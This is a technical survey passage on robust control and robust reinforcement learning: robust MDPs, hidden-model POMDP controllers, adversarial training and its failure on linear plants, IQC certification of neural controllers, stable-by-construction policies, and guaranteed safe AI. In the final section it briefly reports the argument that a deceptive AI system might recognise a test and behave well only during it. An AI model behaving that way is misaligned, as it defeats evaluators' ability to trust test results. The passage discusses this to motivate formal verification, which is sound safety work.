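Dropping the rectangularity assumption altogether makes the problem much harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the best robust policy for a general set is NP-hard, and so is computing the worst case of a given policy. The best policy may also need memory. They also showed that the problem stays tractable under a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, which requires independence between states but allows the actions within one state to depend on the same unknown. For example, let action A pay 10 with probability p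 and action B pay 10 with probability 1 − p, with p again in [0.4, 0.6]. Either action alone is worth 4 in the worst case, but choosing between them by a coin toss is worth 5 whatever p is. Full rectangularity values the coin toss at 4 because it treats the two actions' probabilities as independent.

Dynamic programming is unlikely to extend much beyond these two kinds of set. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that they are the only ones for which it evaluates policies correctly whatever the rewards are. It also works for several looser structures if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but the answer is then the same as for the smallest rectangular set containing the original, so it is no less conservative. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026)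 gives a common solution method for a broad class of the tractable cases.

A designer who knows about a shared cause can still use that knowledge when estimating the set. In the two-step task, both steps depend on the same p, so pooling their data narrows the interval. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) applies this idea to MDPs whose transitions depend on common parameters. Its method gave tighter sets and better guaranteed performance than using a separate interval for every transition, in several cases by orders of magnitude.

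### One controller for a family of hidden models

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) avoids rectangularity by letting the adversary choose the model only once, at the start. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy receives observations instead of the state. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite list of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. One of them is the true model, and it never changes. The setting is the same as in simultaneous stabilisation, except that the goal is high reward instead of stability.

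The policy is a finite-state controller with a small number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node. In the paper's introductory example, a robot must cross a small grid while the wind pushes it south, and an obstacle is in one of three places. The robot observes only whether there is an obstacle in its row, not its own position. A controller optimised for any one obstacle location hits the obstacle at least once on average in some other location. A robust controller with two memory nodes identifies the obstacle's location, and its worst-case penalty corresponds to at most a 2% chance of a single collision.

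No algorithm can find the best controller in every case, because the problem is undecidable. Galesloot and colleagues therefore search for a good one:

1. Compute which model in the family is worst for the current controller.
2. Take ten gradient steps that improve the controller on that model.
3. Repeat until the time runs out, then return the controller with the best worst-case score so far.

The last step has to take earlier models into account because improving the controller on one model can make it worse on another. The first step would be far too slow if it tried every model in turn. But the models share most of their transitions, since moving an obstacle changes only the transitions near it. The method therefore merges them into one compact model, which a verification program called PAYNT uses to find the worst model in the set.

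Galesloot and colleagues compared the method, RFPG, with an existing POMDP solver and ordinary gradient ascent. They used each baseline both to solve the models separately, keeping the most robust result, and to optimise the average over all of them. The baselines couldn't handle whole families, so they received ten random models from each. RFPG ran once on the same ten and once on the whole family. Every method had an hour, and the results are averages over ten random selections of models. The table shows worst-case scores over the whole family, relative to RFPG trained on all of it. Higher is better.

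| Task | Models in the family | Best baseline, ten models | RFPG, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 grid, two obstacles | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoiding patrols on a grid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Planning for a Mars rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 8×8 grid, five obstacles | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management of a device | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

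On the three largest families, no baseline got above 81% of RFPG's score. For the rover and the five obstacles, though, RFPG was only slightly ahead of the best baseline when both had the same ten models, so most of its advantage there came from using the whole family. A baseline did better than RFPG at network scheduling. The patrol results vary too much between selections to rank the methods.

In one run with five obstacles, training for robustness improved the worst-case score but lowered the score on a single model. Hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 100. Gradient ascent on one model produced a controller that scored −24 on that model but −431 on the worst of the 12,000. RFPG, trained on ten models, scored −94 on that same model and −220 on the worst. With the whole family available, its worst score rose to −206.

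Galesloot and colleagues also replaced the worst model in each round with a random one, which is close to domain randomisation. This did almost as well on the 140 network models. On the 131,000 power-management models it did much worse, and the worst-case score fluctuated wildly during training, presumably because a random draw rarely picks a model that matters for the worst case.

The worst-case score is the computed minimum over the family, so it is a guaranteed lower bound if the true model is in the family. But the largest of these models has only about 13,000 states, whereas a robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous. For continuous systems, researchers usually search for the worst case by training a second policy.

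### Training against an adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two neural networks, a protagonist and an adversary, in a physics simulator. The protagonist controlled a simulated robot. The adversary applied forces to chosen points on the robot, such as its feet, and received the negative of the protagonist's reward. Training alternated between the two networks, improving one while the other was held fixed.

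The forces stand for errors in the model. If the designer believes that x(t+1) = a₀ x(t) + u(t) but the true coefficient is a, the error has the same effect as an extra force (a − a₀) x(t) at every step. Unlike random noise, an adversary that observes the state can produce exactly this force. But if its strength is limited to F, it can imitate the error only while |a − a₀| |x| stays below F, which excludes large motions.

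In simulated tests without an adversary, the best protagonist scored 5,444 on a running robot called HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 on a two-legged walker, compared with 5,418. It scored about 1% lower than ordinary training on a hopping robot and a swimming one, and both methods got full marks for balancing a pendulum. The more important tests, also in simulation, changed the robot's mass and friction after training. The adversarially trained policies kept more of their reward for most combinations, although they had trained with only one value of each.

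The designer must choose how strong the adversary can be. Pinto and colleagues warn that large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. The force limit thus plays the same role as the size of the uncertainty set, but the method provides no way to convert it into a range of masses or frictions.

### How the game can destabilise a linear plant

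Pinto and colleagues took the idea from H-infinity control, which Morimoto and Doya had brought into reinforcement learning in 2005. For a plant with one state, one input u and a disturbance w, H-infinity control is a game over the sum of

x² + u² − γ²w²

at all time steps. The controller makes this sum small and the adversary makes it large, paying γ² for each unit of squared force. If the peak gain from w to the vector (x, u) is below γ, force always costs the adversary more than it gains in the long run. If the gain is above γ, the adversary can make the sum grow without limit. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies the cases in between, with both random noise and an adversary of limited average power. Removing the adversary gives the LQR problem and removing the noise gives the H-infinity problem.

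Linear plants are simple enough to check whether alternating training actually solves this game. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found that it can fail even with exact gradients. Their example is

x(t+1) = 2.7 x(t) − 0.45 u(t) − 0.15 w(t), with γ = 1.44

With the controller u = 4.6x and no adversary, the state is multiplied by 0.63 at each step, so the loop is comfortably stable. Suppose the controller is then held fixed while the adversary improves. If the adversary applies w = −2.47x, the state stays constant instead of shrinking. Each step then adds 22.2x² to the sum the adversary is maximizing and subtracts a penalty of only 12.6x² for its action, so its total grows without limit. The adversary therefore has no best strategy, and in the experiment its updates drove the loop straight into instability.

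With u = 5.5x, which is close to the solution of the game, an adversary that held the state constant would incur a penalty of 55x² per step and receive only 31x² in return. Controller gains between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilise this plant when there is no disturbance, but only those between about 4.95 and 6.66 also keep the peak gain below 1.44. Zhang and colleagues call a controller that does both "robustly stabilising".

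Starting inside that narrower range isn't enough if each player trains for too long. From u = 6.6x, the adversary converges to w = 2.56x and the loop remains stable. The controller then trains against this fixed adversary, whose force subtracts 13.6x² per step from the sum the controller is minimizing. By weakening its gain to 2.92, the controller can hold the state constant while adding only 9.6x² per step, so it too can improve its total without limit. But this controller is useless, because the state grows by 38% per step if the adversary stops pushing.

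Zhang and colleagues fix both problems. In their algorithm, the adversary finds its best response to the current controller, the controller takes one small step, and the adversary starts again. They prove that this keeps the controller robustly stabilising throughout and converges to the solution, provided that it starts from a robustly stabilising controller. To find one, they begin with any stabilising controller and lower the peak gain directly until it is below γ. In the example, this made training from u = 4.6x converge, even when the controller and adversary simply alternated single steps.

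In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later proved global convergence for a version that learns from sampled trajectories instead of a model. These proofs cover only linear plants, and neural networks controlling nonlinear robots have no comparable guarantee. The failure of alternating training on a plant with one state is a reason to distrust it on those robots too.

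### Deep robust reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods don't use an adversary that applies forces. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) returns to robust MDPs and defines P(s, a) as the set of all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, of the simulator's. For the action that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8, ε = 0.105 allows the probability to fall to 0.6. The action with a certain reward of 7 has the higher worst-case expected reward once ε exceeds 0.028.

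Searching through all these distributions would be impossible for a robot, but a standard duality formula replaces the search with a single number η:

min over p of E_p[V] = max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η }

The average on the right uses only the simulator's distribution. In the example, η = 0.098 gives the worst case of 6. Fujinami and colleagues used the same exponential to move between average and worst-case cost in LQR. Kim and Sreenath train a network to predict η for each state and action. They also train on a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and give more weight to those where the policy does badly. They report that their method outperforms earlier robust methods, including on dynamics outside the training range.

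The formula also shows why taking the worst of a few sampled outcomes is too pessimistic. With 16 equally likely samples, putting all the probability on the worst one requires a divergence of log 16, or about 2.8, far more than the 0.105 in the example.

But a divergence ball contains only distributions over outcomes that the simulator can produce, so if the simulator is deterministic, the ball contains only the simulator's own prediction. Kim and Sreenath avoid this by drawing next states from their collection of simulators, but the set then depends again on which parameters the designer thought of varying. A delay missing from every simulator stays outside the set, however large ε is.

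Researchers have usually tested each method on its own tasks and against one kind of disturbance, so it is hard to judge how well the field as a whole is doing. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark of more than sixty tasks that can disturb a policy's observations, its actions or the environment. On the difficult tasks, current algorithms often fell short even when only one of these was disturbed. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) still criticises inconsistent evaluation and poor reproducibility, and provides a library of standard attacks and defences.

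A demanding test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) does this on four simulated control tasks with five random seeds, and its method scores higher than the alternatives on all four. This is still like having only the lower bound on μ, since a better adversary might find a worse case.

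### Choosing the set, or leaving it open

All these methods require the designer to choose the set before training, at the risk of making it too small or too conservative. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) instead starts from a finished policy and looks for the largest set of observation errors for which the policy's loss of reward stays within a chosen tolerance, with different limits for different states and sensors. This set describes what the policy can withstand, so the engineer still has to compare it with the errors of the actual sensors.

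Another response is to train one policy for many sets and tell it which one applies. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) calls this multi-set robustness. Its algorithm uses early experience to narrow the set where it can and acts robustly against the remaining uncertainty. On new environments, it performed better in the worst case than earlier methods that relied only on identifying the plant or only on robust training.

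For the scalar plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), a policy of this kind needs no training. It takes the endpoints of the interval for a as inputs and uses minus the midpoint as its gain. If data narrow the interval from [0.3, 1.8] to [1.5, 1.8], the gain changes from −1.05 to −1.65, and the most that can remain of a disturbance after one step falls from 75% to 15%.

The better performance depends on the narrower set containing the true plant. If a is really 0.3, the cautious gain of −1.05 still stabilises the plant, but the gain of −1.65 multiplies the state by −1.35 at every step, so the state diverges.

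## Proving that a neural-network controller stabilises a whole set

Training an adversary against a finished policy can reveal a plant that the policy fails to stabilise, but only a proof can show that it stabilises every plant in the set. Robust control has such proofs for linear controllers, and a neural network is linear except for the nonlinear functions in its units. Engineers therefore separate these functions out and treat them as one more bounded uncertainty, like the actuator errors in the distillation column.

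### A neuron as an uncertain gain

Take the plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), with a anywhere in [0.9, 1.2], and a policy with a single neuron:

u = −(0.8/w) tanh(wx)

Here w is a positive weight, and tanh has slope 1 at zero and levels off at ±1. If v = wx is the neuron's input, the closed loop is x(t+1) = (a − g) x(t), where g = 0.8 tanh(v)/v is the policy's effective gain.

The simplest way to bound the neuron is to place its graph between two straight lines through the origin, with slopes α and β:

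(tanh(v) − αv)(βv − tanh(v)) ≥ 0

Engineers call this a sector bound, and Lur'e and Postnikov used the same description in 1944. For tanh, the slopes 0 and 1 are valid for every v. But this global sector also contains the zero function, so g could be 0, and the plant with a = 1.2 would then diverge. The global bound is therefore too loose to prove stability.

No better bound could prove stability for every x, because the loop fails when x is large. The input never exceeds 0.8/w, so if a = 1.2 and x is above 4/w, the input is too small to cancel the growth of 0.2x.

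A local bound on tanh(v)/v works. For |v| up to 3, tanh(v)/v is at least 0.33, so g lies between 0.26 and 0.8, and a − g lies between 0.1 and 0.94. The state therefore shrinks at every step for every plant in the set and never leaves the region where the bound holds. The same argument works for |v| up to 3.99, where g is still just above 0.2, and this range covers almost the entire region from which the loop can recover. A smaller region gives a stronger guarantee, since the state shrinks by at least 40% per step if |v| starts below 1.

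### Integral quadratic constraints

With many neurons and several states, a computer has to find the proof, and it uses the sector bound in its quadratic form. In the example, let q = tanh(v) and α = 0.33, which is valid for |v| up to 3. If a = 1.2, one step changes v to 1.2v − 0.8q, and

(1.2v − 0.8q)² − v² + 1.6 (q − 0.33v)(v − q) = −0.088v² + 0.208vq − 0.96q²

The right-hand side is negative unless v and q are both zero. The last term on the left is nonnegative within the sector, so v² must shrink. The multiplier 1.6 also works for a = 0.9. The left-hand side is convex in a, so the same multiplier works for every a in between. With α = 0 no multiplier works, because setting q = 0 leaves 0.44v², which is positive.

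In 1997 Megretski and Rantzer published a general framework for proofs of this kind. An integral quadratic constraint, or IQC, restricts the input p and output q of an uncertain element by

∫ [p̂(jω); q̂(jω)]* Π(jω) [p̂(jω); q̂(jω)] dω ≥ 0

where p̂ and q̂ are the Fourier transforms of the two signals, the star stands for the conjugate transpose, and the integral runs over all frequencies. The matrix Π, called the multiplier, depends on the kind of element. For an element with a gain of at most δ, it can be [δ² 0; 0 −1]. For a sector bound, Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, give

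Π = [−αβ, (α+β)/2; (α+β)/2, −1]

which is the product of the two brackets in matrix form.

Let M be the known part of the loop, so that p = Mq. Under some technical conditions, the loop is stable if there is an ε > 0 such that, at every frequency,

[M; I]* Π [M; I] ≤ −εI

With the first multiplier and δ = 1, this is the small-gain test. If the loop contains several uncertain elements, the designer adds their constraints together, using non-negative weights found by computer. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma replaces a condition at infinitely many frequencies with a single matrix inequality, so the search for the weights is convex. One test can cover neurons, delays and unmodelled dynamics together.

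### Learning beside a robust controller

In *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (2001), Kretchmar, Young and colleagues used integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) to keep a control loop stable while a neural network was still learning. The plant received the sum of the network's output and a robust controller's output. One kind of IQC described the tanh neurons, and another described the changing weights, assuming that each weight stays within a given range and changes slowly.

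Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, describes the procedure:

1. Compute how far the weights can move from their current values without losing the stability guarantee. These ranges form a box.
2. Train the network by reinforcement learning until a weight reaches the edge of the box.
3. Compute a new box around the current weights and continue.

The edge of a box is not a permanent limit on a weight, because the next box may extend further in the same direction.

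On a simple simulated positioning task, the network reduced the squared tracking error from 33.2 to 11.7. This is weak evidence of its value, because Kretchmar deliberately started from a poor controller, and raising its gain to 1 would have made it optimal.

A simulated distillation column with errors in its inputs was a harder test. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, by Anderson, Young and colleagues, reports a squared error of 0.646 for a controller designed for the nominal model, 0.286 for a robust controller, and 0.243 for the robust controller with the network added. Learning on the actual plant therefore cut the robust controller's error by 15%. Without the stability constraints, the network eventually performed just as well, but the loop was unstable at times during training.

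### A certified steering policy

An engineer may also want to certify a policy that someone has already trained. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, do this in three steps:

1. Assume limits on the inputs to the first layer of neurons. These imply limits on the layer's outputs, which in turn limit the inputs to the next layer, and so on through the network.
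2. Use these limits to give every neuron its own local sector.
3. Search for a matrix P such that xᵀPx shrinks at every step for every plant in the set, and such that the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 lies inside the region where the assumed limits hold.

The third step is a convex problem. If it has a solution, the loop returns to equilibrium from every starting state in the ellipsoid, which engineers call a certified region of attraction. Tight limits give narrow sectors but allow only a small ellipsoid, and if the limits are too loose, the sectors may be too wide for any proof.

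The same method can handle some nonlinear plants. For a pendulum, Yin and colleagues replace sin θ with θ and treat the difference as another uncertain element. As long as the angle stays within 0.73 radians (42 degrees), this element lies in the sector from 0 to 0.087.

The main example is a car that has to stay in its lane at 28 metres per second. The model's four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error, and the rates at which these change. Reinforcement learning produced a policy with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The uncertainty set allows any stable linear error in the steering actuator with a gain of up to 10%, and the analysis also accounts for the steering limit of 30 degrees.

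A sector bound lets a neuron's effective gain change arbitrarily from one step to the next, even though its activation function, tanh, is fixed. Yin and colleagues therefore added an integral quadratic constraint (IQC) that uses the slope of tanh to link a neuron's behaviour at successive steps. This made the certified region about 1.9 times as large by volume and raised the largest usable limit on the first layer's inputs from 0.67 to 1.4.

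The certificate holds on a straight road. It covers errors in the actuator but not in the car's mass, speed or tyre stiffness, which are fixed in the model. To cover those, an engineer would have to add them to the uncertainty set and repeat the test, which might then certify a smaller region.

### Policies that are stable by construction

If the test fails, the engineer has to train another policy and test it too. In *Youla-REN*, Wang and Manchester (2021) avoid this by searching only among policies that keep the loop stable whatever weights training gives them.

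Their method starts with an ordinary stabilising controller and a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its measurements. The network receives only the prediction errors, and the plant receives the sum of the network's output and the controller's. For the scalar plant with a disturbance d(t), the prediction error is

x(t+1) − â x(t) − u(t) = (a − â) x(t) + d(t)

where â is the value of a in the model. If the model is exact, the error is simply d(t), which the network's earlier outputs cannot influence. The network is then not part of a feedback loop, so it can't destabilise the plant as long as it is stable itself.

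*Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) notes that, for a known linear plant, this restriction excludes no linear stabilising controller. The network replaces the stable system Q in the Youla-Kučera formula.

The network must be stable for every choice of weights. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) meets this requirement because its weights come from a formula that always produces a contracting network, meaning that two copies with different initial internal states but the same inputs converge exponentially. The formula can also limit the network's gain. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the formula's parameters without constraints.

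### What this guarantees for an uncertain plant

If the model is wrong, the term (a − â) x(t) depends on earlier inputs, so the network is part of a feedback loop again and its gain needs a limit. Suppose a is in [0.9, 1.2], â is 1.05 and the ordinary controller is u = −1.05x. Without the network, at most 15% of the state remains after each step. The gain from the network's output to the state is therefore at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and the gain to the prediction error is at most 0.15 times that, or about 0.18. By the small-gain test, any stable network with a gain below 5.67 keeps every plant in the set stable. If the network received x itself, the limit would be 0.85.

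In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this condition, in which the limit can vary with frequency. They also found that for a nonlinear plant with partial measurements and unknown disturbances, even an exact model gives a weaker guarantee. Trajectories from different starting points come within a distance proportional to the size of the disturbances, but may never meet.

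One test used the plant from Doyle's 1978 counterexample. The REN policies converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. Networks that received the measurements directly never came close to that cost, and some that seemed stable during the 100-second training runs diverged in longer ones.

However, the guarantee in this test covered only the exact model. With the weights and noise that Barbara and colleagues chose, the optimal continuous-time controller becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.003% stronger than expected. A policy that comes close to this optimum is probably very fragile too.

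Another test did include an uncertain plant, a linearised model of a cart balancing a ten-metre pole with a mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. Training sampled masses at random from this range, as in domain randomisation, and a small-gain test determined the limit on the network's gain. The resulting policy was stable for all masses in the range. It performed almost as well as a standard LQG controller designed for the true mass, so the guarantee reduced the reward only slightly. A common type of recurrent network without a gain limit did well for most masses but became unstable with the lightest poles.

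How much reward is lost depends heavily on the policy's structure. When Barbara and colleagues gave the network the measurements instead of the prediction errors, the stability condition required a much lower gain, and performance dropped sharply. Making Q linear, or using the same gain limit at all frequencies, also reduced the reward.

According to *MAD* (2025), methods based on Youla's formula are limited because a rich class of stable networks is hard to describe. MAD policies use a stable network only to set the magnitude of the control input, while an unrestricted network sets its direction from the current state.

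### What engineers had certified by 2026

*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that quadratic constraints make these problems tractable but introduce conservatism. Many recent methods instead train a second network, V, as a Lyapunov function. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that V decreases everywhere in a region except at the equilibrium. The proof has to cover every point, so verifiers often divide the region into small boxes. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 1,000 boxes for three variables and a trillion for twelve.

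Better verifiers have made it practical to prove stability over larger regions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends α,β-CROWN, a leading neural-network verifier, to continuous-time plants. It reports speedups of up to 40 to 10,000 times over dReal, an established solver for such proofs, depending on the system. Its training method produced regions of attraction with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods.

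The certified systems are still small. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal certified a controller for a simulated three-state system that levitates an iron ball at a chosen height. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on stabilising a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The benchmark uses a small neural network to approximate the quadrotor's motion, so a proof applies to the approximation. It would extend to the original equations only if the uncertainty set also covered the approximation error.

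Zenati and Aouf certify performance as well as stability. They compute the largest possible deviation between the uncertain loop and a trusted reference model. They tested the method on a one-joint robot arm and a model of the Apollo lander descending through an atmosphere.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls high-dimensional verification an open challenge for all methods that use neural Lyapunov functions. OpenAI's robot hand and its policy are much larger than any of these systems, so a proof of this kind for them is well beyond current methods.

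### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs to much more general AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of powerful systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their framework has three components, each with a counterpart in robust control.

| Guaranteed safe AI | Robust control |
|---|---|
| World model: how the AI system affects its surroundings | Uncertainty set |
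| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | Stability or a performance target |
| Verifier: produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model | Small-gain, μ or IQC test |

The world model can be a single model (a nominal model), a set of models (an uncertainty set) or a probability distribution over models (a collection of randomised simulators). The guarantee can be a strict proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

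Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone isn't enough for powerful systems. Testers may miss serious failures, and their results apply only if the system later meets conditions similar to those in the tests. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

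A rule against harming people is much harder to specify than a control objective. "The state returns to zero" is a precise mathematical statement, but the rule needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for these definitions and acknowledge that neither concept is easy to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a distribution over them.

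There may be no world model that covers the real world, and without one we can't rely on the proof to predict what will actually happen. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that even accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in a model's observations, memory or dynamics can still lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition partly addresses the problem of coverage, because the model needs to include only the effects that matter for the specification and should, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents keep refining such models as they operate, and cites methods that measure the error a simplified model introduces. But someone still has to know which effects matter. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests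 because they expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, but those situations are just as much a problem for a world model written in advance. Overestimating also makes the analysis more conservative, and if the set of possibilities is too large, there may be no useful system that can be proved safe.
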